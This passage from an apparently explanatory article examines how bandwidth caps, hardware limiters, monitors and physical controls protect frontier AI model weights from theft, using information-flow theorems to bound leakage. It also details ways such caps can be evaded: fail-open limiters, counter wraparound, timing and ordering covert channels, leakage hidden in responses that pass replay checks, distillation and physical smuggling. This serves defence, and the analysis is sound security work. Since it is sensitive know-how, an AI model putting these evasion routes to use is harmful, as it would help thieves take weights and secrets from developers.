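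SC-7(10), which concerns exfiltration, requires organisations to physically limit the outbound bandwidth of each enclave. The limits must be enforced in hardware, and should hold even if nobody detects the theft. Monitoring, byte accounting and checks for hidden data supplement them. The main stated assumption is that the weights are much larger than the outputs that need to leave. If they aren't, the developer needs other controls.

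Under SC-7(21), which concerns isolation, each enclave must fit within one physical facility. A company may have several enclaves, but it can't connect them directly by network. It must move any data too large for the outbound limit on encrypted physical media, such as drives in a locked case.

Thiergart and colleagues leave the most important number open in their draft, listing the specific bandwidth thresholds among their unresolved questions, along with whether to isolate at the level of a rack, a room or a building. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, but note that this doesn't imply endorsement. *Guy*, a profile of a co-author published by the research training programme MATS, reports that the team is now prototyping mock SL5 data centres with frontier AI companies.

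### Transfers that don't fit under the cap

These rules hamper training across several sites the most. The sites must repeatedly combine their updates, and in the simplest methods each exchange is about as large as the model. At 32 kbit/s, sending 1 TB would take almost eight years. A courier who delivers a 1 TB drive every day averages 93 Mbit/s, nearly 3,000 times as fast, but ordinary training may need an exchange every few seconds. Thiergart and colleagues concede that training across sites may be infeasible under this constraint. As a speculative alternative, they mention reinforcement learning in which the sites exchange updates on physical media once a day.

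The draft's rule might be relaxed if long-distance connections could be made safe enough. The draft already requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, one after the other, on links between facilities. It leaves open whether even this would stop a state attacker, and asks for evidence. Encryption alone wouldn't remove the need for a cap, since an attacker inside the enclave can read the weights before the devices encrypt them.

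Frequent releases cause a similar problem for a company that only serves models. To send a new 1 TB version to another site every week, the company would need a 13 Mbit/s link, and a thief could use that link to take 62.5 GB in about ten and a half hours. If the new version differs only by a 10 GB add-on, the link could be a hundred times slower. Otherwise the company has to send new versions on physical drives and release them less often.

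The cap does not limit data carried on drives, so drives need their own protection. If a compromised server encrypts the data, the attacker can choose the key, and an accomplice who steals the drive can read it. A separate device should therefore encrypt the data with a key that only the receiving enclave can use. Staff should record the serial number of every drive that enters or leaves and account for the drive at the other end. Thiergart and colleagues also require two people to authorise operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff.

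The pressure to lift the cap is greatest in emergencies. During an outage, an engineer may want to send a large error log to an outside expert immediately. If the engineer lifts the limit on a 1 Gbit/s link for ten minutes, 75 GB can leave, more than the 62.5 GB that was supposed to take 180 days. It's safer to grant a fixed number of extra bytes that expire after an hour. An extra 2 GB would shorten the 180 days by about six days, and the developer can subtract those bytes from the remaining allowance.

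An exception to the bandwidth cap must never turn off the byte counter. Anthropic had a similar failure with a different safeguard. From May 2025 to April 2026, traffic from the companies that supply its human feedback ran without the filters meant to block dangerous biological content. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also disabled the log of what they would have flagged. If an exception to the cap also stopped the byte count, the developer couldn't tell afterwards how much data had left.

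### Testing the cap

NIST's control on exfiltration includes regular tests, and the SL5 draft lets each organisation decide how often to run them. The developer should also repeat the tests after any change to the network. The tests below use the small research service, with r at 32 kbit/s and b at 350 MB. The testers send random data instead of weights, so nothing valuable leaves if the cap fails.

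| Test | Correct result | What a failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| Trace every cable and management port, then unplug the capped link | Nothing from the enclave reaches the outside | A port that isn't on the plan shows a connection, or data still arrives at an outside receiver |
| Send as much as possible for 24 hours from a host the testers fully control | The receiver gets at most about 700 MB | The receiver gets several gigabytes |
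| Repeat from two hosts at once | The total stays at 700 MB | The total doubles, which suggests a separate cap for each host |
| Compare the limiter's count with those of the next device and the receiver | The counts differ by a small, constant percentage for headers | The gap grows over time, or one count suddenly drops |
| Cut the power to one limiter, then restore it | Traffic stops, then resumes with an empty bucket and the old lifetime total | Traffic continues at full speed, a new burst follows the restart, or the total returns to zero |
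| Trigger the alarm at an unannounced time and order a shutdown | Someone responds and the link goes dead within the planned time | The alarm appears on a screen nobody is watching, or data keeps arriving after the order |

The testers should compare the result of the second test with b + r × t, because the average rate alone can mislead them. In the first hour, the service may legitimately send the full 350 MB burst plus another 14 MB, which averages about 810 kbit/s, 25 times the nominal rate. Testers therefore learn little about r from a one-hour test. Over 24 hours, the burst and the rate each account for about half of the 700 MB, so an error in either should be visible.

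A 32-bit network byte counter returns to zero after about 4.3 GB. At 93 Mbit/s, the rate of the hypothetical mass-market service without compression, it resets every six minutes, so monitoring software that reads it once an hour will miss most of the traffic. The tester sees a total that is too low by a multiple of 4.3 GB, while the receiver's count is correct. Using 64-bit counters solves the problem.

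Cutting the power tests whether the limiter *fails closed*, meaning that traffic stops when the limiter breaks. Many commercial network devices can instead connect their two ports directly when they lose power, so that a fault doesn't interrupt the business. In a limiter, this would let a thief remove the cap by breaking the device. Developers who want the service to survive a fault can install two limiters side by side and give each half the rate and half the burst allowance. If one fails, the service slows down but traffic stays within the cap.

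The alarm rehearsal should measure the time t from the first unusual traffic to the link shutting off. In that time, a thief can take up to b + r × t. Over 24 hours, this is at most 700 MB for the small service but about 57 GB for the mass-market service at 5.3 Mbit/s, which is more than nine tenths of a 62.5 GB model. The mass-market service therefore has to shut off the link automatically, before people investigate.

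The shutdown command should also have its own route to the limiter. If it travels over the link that the thief is filling, it may arrive late or not at all. Testers can check this by sending the command while the link is saturated. A switch that physically disconnects the cable takes longer to reach at night, but it works even if the limiter's software has failed.

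## What a cap proves, and what it leaves open

A developer whose cap passes these tests can state the maximum number of bits that could have left by a given date. A theorem from *quantitative information flow*, the study of how much a program's outputs reveal about its secrets, converts that number into a limit on how much an attacker could have learned about the weights. The theorem has a short proof and holds however skilled the attacker is. But it limits only the amount of information, and some attackers need very little information to do a lot of harm.

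### Comparing two runs

Yasuoka and Terauchi (2012), in *Quantitative Information Flow as Safety and Liveness Hyperproperties*, define noninterference for a program M with a secret input h. The program has this property if M(h) = M(h′) for every pair of possible secrets. A model service also has inputs that aren't secret, so the condition becomes

output(w, x) = output(w′, x) for all weights w and w′ and all inputs x

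Here x stands for the prompts, settings and seeds, along with their arrival times. The output is everything an outsider can observe. An engineer could look for a violation by loading two sets of weights, running the lawyer's contract through each with the same seed, and comparing the summaries. A single different word would show that the service lacks the property.

Every useful service fails this test, so an engineer learns very little from a failure. Yasuoka and Terauchi compare a login program, which reveals only whether a guessed password is right, with a program that prints the password. Neither satisfies noninterference, but printing the password is much worse, so a developer needs a measure that distinguishes between such programs.

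### The leakage theorem

Smith (2009), in *On the Foundations of Quantitative Information Flow*, proposed measuring a secret's *vulnerability*, the probability that an observer guesses it correctly in one try. Suppose this probability is V before the observer has seen any output, and the observer can see at most 2^k different outputs. Then

chance of guessing the secret afterwards ≤ 2^k × V

The proof takes a few lines. After seeing an output y, the observer does best by naming the secret w that is now the most likely. The overall chance of being right is therefore

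sum over all y of the largest value of P(w) × P(y given w)

P(w) is at most V, and P(y given w) is at most 1, so each term is at most V. There are at most 2^k terms, so the sum is at most 2^k × V.

The proof doesn't depend on how the program chooses its outputs, so the theorem holds even if the attacker wrote the program and fully controls the inference server.

Smith measures *min-entropy leakage* in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which the chance of a correct guess grows. By the theorem, it can't exceed k. If the program makes no random choices and all secrets are equally likely, the leakage equals the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible outputs. Smith later co-wrote a textbook on the subject, *The Science of Quantitative Information Flow* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2020).

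A 4-bit secret has 16 possible values. If they are equally likely, an observer who has seen nothing guesses correctly one time in 16. The table shows what happens when a program outputs a single bit (k = 1).

| What the output bit shows | Chance of a correct guess | Min-entropy leakage | Average information (Shannon) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because it is always 0 | 1/16 | 0 bits | 0 bits |
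| The first bit of the secret | 1/8 | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Whether the secret is 0110 | 1/8 | 1 bit | 0.34 bits |

In the last row, the answer is yes one time in 16, and the observer then knows the secret. Otherwise, the observer guesses one of the 15 remaining values. Each case adds 1/16 to the chance of success, for a total of 1/8. No other rule for choosing the output bit can do better.

The last column uses an older measure, based on the average entropy that Claude Shannon introduced in the 1940s. According to *Model Counting Modulo Theories* (2015), this measure also cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of outputs. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of lecture slides on Smith's paper, lists two checks for any measure of leakage: it should be zero under noninterference, and larger values should mean more danger. Shannon's measure passes the first check but fails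 the second, because an average can hide a serious risk.

Smith describes a program that reveals the whole secret one time in eight and almost nothing otherwise. By the average measure, about seven eighths of the secret is safe, which obscures the chance of losing all of it. A developer could make the same mistake by reporting that an attack would extract 125 GB of a 1 TB model on average, when it has a one-in-eight chance of extracting everything. The limit should therefore apply to every period, not to an average over many periods.

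### Attacker-chosen prompts

The thief's outside partner can choose each prompt after reading the previous replies. Suppose the partner can ask for any one bit of the 4-bit secret. The reply has only two possible values whichever bit the partner picks, so the chance of a correct guess rises to at most 1/8. Four questions allow 16 sequences of replies, which is enough to identify the secret, but the server must send four bits to answer them.

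*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (Mestel, 2019) proves the general result. A strategy is a rule that fixes the observer's next prompt for every possible sequence of replies so far. Once the observer has chosen a strategy, the replies determine the prompts, so only the replies can vary. The most that a system with no random choices can leak is the logarithm of the number of reply sequences possible under the observer's best strategy. Choosing prompts at random doesn't help the observer, because a random mix of fixed strategies can't extract more than the best of them.

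Clever prompts can therefore help the thief use more of the link's capacity, but they can't increase that capacity. The 40 TB of prompts the hypothetical service receives each day don't add to the leakage either, because they travel inwards.

Mestel also shows that in systems with a finite number of states and no random choices, leakage grows either logarithmically or linearly over time. Mestel calls logarithmic growth safe and linear growth dangerous. A server that can only choose the second at which it goes silent leaks logarithmically. Over a day it has about 86,400 choices, which can convey about 16 bits. A service capped at r bits per second can leak r × t bits in t seconds, which is linear and therefore dangerous by this standard. The developer can tolerate this for a while only because the weights are so large. A lifetime limit on outbound data would stop the growth.

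### A claim about the weights

By the token-bucket rule, at most b + r × t bits can leave in any t seconds. Let S be the effective size of the weights in bits, and suppose that a thief who has received nothing has a chance of at most 2^−S of producing a model worth having. Then the theorem gives

chance of success after t seconds ≤ 2^(b + r × t − S)

For the research service with 1,000 users, r is 32 kbit/s and b is 350 MB. If the thief needs 62.5 GB, S is 5 × 10^11 bits. After 90 days, the exponent is about −250 billion, so the thief has practically no chance of success. The exponent reaches zero on day 180, and from then on the theorem no longer limits that chance.

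The change is sudden, with the exponent still at about −115 million an hour before the end. The thief can't make up the difference by guessing. Smith notes that m guesses raise the chance of success by at most a factor of m, so even 2^100 guesses, far more than any computer could make, would save the thief only the 100 bits that the link carries in three milliseconds.

### Why one counter is enough

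A byte counter can show from a single run whether more than b + r × t bits have left. If so, the developer knows the system broke the rule without having to know what the bits meant or what would have happened with other weights.

Noninterference is harder to check because no single run can violate it. A violation consists of two runs with the same inputs but different secrets and different outputs. Yasuoka and Terauchi class it as a *2-safety* property, meaning two runs can be enough to disprove it.

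Disproving a bound on leakage can take even more runs. Yasuoka and Terauchi show that a tester may need 2^q + 1 runs, rounded down, each with a different output, to disprove the claim that a program leaks at most q bits of min-entropy. A 1-bit limit may therefore take three runs. For the 32,000 bits that the research service can send in one second, the number of runs has 9,633 digits. If the limit is on leakage measured by Shannon entropy, no fixed number of runs is always enough.

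A bandwidth cap limits how many bits any run can send. This limits the number of possible outputs, and therefore how much information can leak. The cap is stricter than it needs to be to limit leakage, since a server that sent a gigabyte of zeros every day would exceed it without revealing anything. But blocking a harmless gigabyte is a small drawback for a rule this easy to check.

The developer needs a proof that the limiter always follows the token-bucket rule, because a low count today doesn't prove that tomorrow's will be low.

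The claim about the weights rests on four premises:

- The count covers every path out.
- It covers the timing, order and length of messages as well as their contents.
- The limiter does what its specification requires.
- The value of S allows for what the thief already knows.

### Counting every path

When data can leave by several paths, an observer sees the combination of their outputs, so the numbers of possible outputs multiply and the bits add. A forgotten 1 Gbit/s maintenance port therefore adds a billion bits per second to the bound, and the limit on the main link no longer matters. The cable tests described earlier check for such ports.

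The weights may also exist outside the boundary, most obviously where the developer trained them, and a thief could copy them from there without facing the cap. The post by Redwood Research suggests training in a separate data centre with even tighter upload limits, then physically moving the finished weights to the data centre that serves customers.

### Timing, order and length

The timing of a message can carry information even if its contents are fixed. If the receiver can distinguish eight time slots in a second, a server sending one empty message can choose any of the eight, which conveys 3 bits. Two empty messages can occupy the slots in 28 ways, which conveys about 4.8 bits.

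The same count applies to the research service, which can send at most 100 packets a second at 32 kbit/s if each has at least a 40-byte header. If the receiver can measure time to a millionth of a second, there are about 2^1468 ways to place 100 packets in a million slots. Timing can therefore carry up to 1.5 kbit/s of extra data, nearly 5% of the cap, which shortens the 180 days by about eight. If the receiver could measure billionths of a second, timing would add 2.5 kbit/s. These figures are pessimistic because the partner sees responses only after the API server has handled them.

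A developer can remove this leak with a fixed schedule. The limiter could send one 4,000-bit packet every eighth of a second, padding any space not filled by text. The inference servers would queue their responses and could not affect when a packet leaves. An outsider would see the same timing and packet lengths whatever the weights were, so the schedule achieves noninterference for timing, though not for contents. The count already includes anything a thief might hide in the padding.

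The schedule places almost no burden on the research service, but a mass-market service would have to run it at its peak rate all day. That would raise the average rate from 5.3 to 10.6 Mbit/s and cut the time a thief needs to take 62.5 GB from 26 hours to 13. A timetable that allows more traffic at busy times reduces this loss of protection, provided the developer sets it in advance and nothing the servers do can change it.

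The order and length of messages need less attention when a device counts every bit on a single link. Sending the same messages in a different order produces a different string of bits, so the count already covers order. Letting the total length vary adds less than one bit to the information an attacker can send. For example, there are 8 strings of exactly three bits and 15 of at most three, including the empty string. The device must also count headers, because they include addresses and lengths that the attacker can choose.

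The order of responses matters more if a developer relies on replay checks, which verify each response separately. The server can arrange 128 correct responses in about 2^716 ways, so their order can convey 5.6 bits per response. At 500 million responses a day, this could leak 350 MB a day, or 62.5 GB in about six months. A trusted device that releases responses in a predetermined order would prevent this leak.

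### An honest limiter

If the limiter is faulty or under the attacker's control, data can leave as fast as the cable can carry it. Greenblatt suggests attaching several independent monitoring systems to the outgoing fibre with optical splitters, which give each monitor its own copy of the signal. Some of the monitors could use hardware from an entirely different manufacturing process, in case someone has built a hidden weakness into the usual parts. The developer could give each monitor a display for staff to read, so that none of them needs a network connection.

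Such monitors can show that the limiter is undercounting, but staff who read the displays once a day would find out too late. A monitor should therefore also be able to trigger a switch that cuts the cable.

Monitors can't prevent leaks through timing, since they only observe traffic. Greenblatt thought it should be possible to make such leaks negligible, but noted that the computers operating the cable might then have to be secure as well. One uncompromised monitor is enough to count the bits, but sending them on a fixed schedule depends on the sending device.

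### What the thief already knows

The theorem holds for any prior knowledge because it limits how much the chance of success can grow, not the chance itself. *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2014) extends the limit to other secrets related to the one the system handles, such as personal data that a model memorised in training. k bits of output can't leak more than k bits about that data, however much an observer knows about how it relates to the weights.

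A thief's prior knowledge can lower S. If the developer made its model by adapting a public one with a 10 GB add-on, a thief who already has the public model needs to steal only the add-on, so S is at most 8 × 10^10 bits instead of 8 × 10^12. The developer has to use the smaller value if such a thief might exist.

A deeper difficulty with S is that the theorem depends on how hard the weights are to guess, whereas compression experiments measure how small known methods can make the file. These can be very different. An ordinary compression program can hardly shrink a terabyte of the binary digits of pi, but a short program can generate all of them. Training is also a program that generates the weights, so a thief who knew the code, data and random choices, and had enough computing power to repeat the training, could reproduce the weights without stealing them.

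S is therefore an estimate for thieves who can't or won't repeat the training. No experiment can prove that a shorter description of the weights doesn't exist, so the developer can't prove how many bits a thief needs, even though it can prove how many left the network.

The theorem also gives a weak bound when partial success counts. Alvim and colleagues let each guess earn a gain between 0 and 1, so that a nearly correct guess can earn partial credit, and show that k bits of leakage can raise the expected gain by at most a factor of 2^k. If a thief values the stolen model at 1 and a free public one at 0.25, the bound allows a gain of 1 after only two bits of leakage. A developer can use the theorem only for an outcome that a thief has almost no chance of reaching without the leak, such as a working copy of one particular model.

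### Slow leaks of small secrets

Security engineers limited the rate of leaks long before anyone worried about model weights. NIST's control SC-31(2) is about limiting known covert channels. It covers two kinds, storage and timing channels, as listed in SPARTA, a catalogue of threats to spacecraft. In a storage channel, one program changes something that another can read, such as an unused header field. In a timing channel, a program varies when things happen.

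An outbound cap covers more than the older approach, because the limiter also counts bits in header fields that nobody knew a thief could use. But with both approaches, short secrets, such as the password in the first example, leak in full even at a low rate. Covert channel researchers therefore use a *small message criterion*, which specifies how long a message the system may leak, in how much time and how accurately.

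The research service's 32 kbit/s link would take about 180 days to transmit the weights, but only eight milliseconds to transmit a 256-bit encryption key. The lawyer's 20,000-token contract would take under a second if it compressed as well as the model responses in the earlier experiments, at 1.45 bits per token. A thief could send out 95,000 such contracts a day. To make the key take 180 days, the developer would have to limit the link to one bit every 17 hours.

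Replay checks don't solve this problem. At the highest rate that escaped detection on Qwen3-30B-A3B, leaking a key takes 17 summaries. The contract, compressed in the same way, would take about 1,900 summaries, which the mass-market service sends in a third of a second. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues conclude that such rates might slow the theft of weights enough but don't prevent the theft of small secrets.

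The number of bits leaked can be a poor guide to harm, as an example from Alvim and colleagues shows. A system stores random 10-bit passwords for 1,000 users and reveals the password of one user chosen at random. The leakage is 10 bits whether an attacker wants every password or only one. If the attacker wants every password, the chance of success rises from 2^−10000 to 2^−9990 and remains negligible. If the attacker needs only one account, no matter whose, it rises from 1 in 1,024 to certainty.

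Encryption keys are small enough to steal despite a cap, so the developer should keep them off the inference servers, in separate devices that use the keys without revealing them. Prompts are also small, but they have to pass through the inference servers, so a cap gives customers no real protection if those servers are compromised. Deleting prompts promptly at least limits the theft to those that arrive while the attacker has access.

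The code used to train the model is also small. Greenblatt points out that an attacker could probably steal a developer's internal code and use it elsewhere. A rival with plenty of computing power might find it almost as useful as the weights.

### Learning from ordinary responses

Customers can also copy some of a model's abilities without breaking into anything. In *distillation*, a developer trains one model on the responses of a stronger one. Companies often use it legitimately to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models.

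Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using distillation to copy abilities from Claude. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. These are Anthropic's own figures, and it has a commercial interest in the dispute. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Anthropic prohibits the use of its services in China. Fortune (2026) asked what counts as standard industry practice.

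A bandwidth cap would hardly affect such a campaign. If each of the 16 million exchanges produced a 500-token summary, the total would be 8 billion tokens, which the hypothetical service generates in 46 minutes. Compressed to 1.45 bits per token, they would take up 1.45 GB, about 2% of what a thief would need to rebuild the weights. Even the 32 kbit/s link could carry them in just over four days. The responses would also pass any replay check, because they are exactly what the model should have produced.

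Defenders of the cap can reply that distillation yields less than theft. A company that distils a model still needs a capable model of its own to train, along with hardware and staff, and it learns about the original only from the responses it collects. A thief who has the weights gets all of the original's abilities at once, and can remove its safeguards and search it for weaknesses.

This is a good argument about complete copies, but Anthropic counted exchanges, not improvements in the other companies' models, so its numbers don't show how much a distilled copy lacks. Moonshot released Kimi K3 five months later, with a programming score close to those of leading American models, but the exchange count doesn't show how much of that, if any, came from Claude. For a buyer who wants one skill, such as programming, a few gigabytes of good examples may provide much of the model's value. To limit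 distillation, a developer has to check who its customers are and watch how they use the service.

### Using the model where it is

An intruder who can't take the weights out may still run the model on the developer's own machines. If the model's output is compressed to 1.45 bits per token, the research service's 32 kbit/s link can carry 22,000 tokens a second, or 1.9 billion a day. That is 19 times what the service's 1,000 researchers normally receive. The intruder may also want very little text. A description of a serious flaw in widely used software might take 2,000 tokens, which the link can carry in a tenth of a second.

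Greenblatt considered unauthorised use of the model on the developer's own hardware probably much less bad than losing the weights, though it could still cause huge problems. This is partly because an intruder loses access to the model once the developer shuts them out, whereas the developer can't recover a stolen copy. Greenblatt guessed that a developer could make it hard to keep up unauthorised use without eventually being detected, but he didn't find his group's ideas for preventing it very compelling. Running a large model takes a lot of computing time, so one possible check is to compare the GPU time used with the requests in the log. However, the intrusions in Mandiant's data lasted weeks or months, which would be plenty of time to use the model.

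### Carrying the weights out

The cap also does not prevent theft on storage devices. Someone who carries out a 1 TB drive in ten minutes moves data at an average of 13 Gbit/s, over 400,000 times the research service's limit.

Greenblatt imagines a data centre with thick concrete walls and a single entrance for people, power and cables, inside a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals. Guards would search and scan everyone leaving, and maintenance staff would work in groups of five who watch each other. He acknowledges that someone might still smuggle out a storage device without metal parts, or hide a small robot in the building during construction to drill its way out later. He still thinks forcing attackers to use physical methods would be a big win.

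Greenblatt is probably right about most criminals, who work remotely. His argument is weaker for the state attackers that the SL5 draft assumes, since states have long experience recruiting insiders. His building is also only a sketch, and he reports no test of it.
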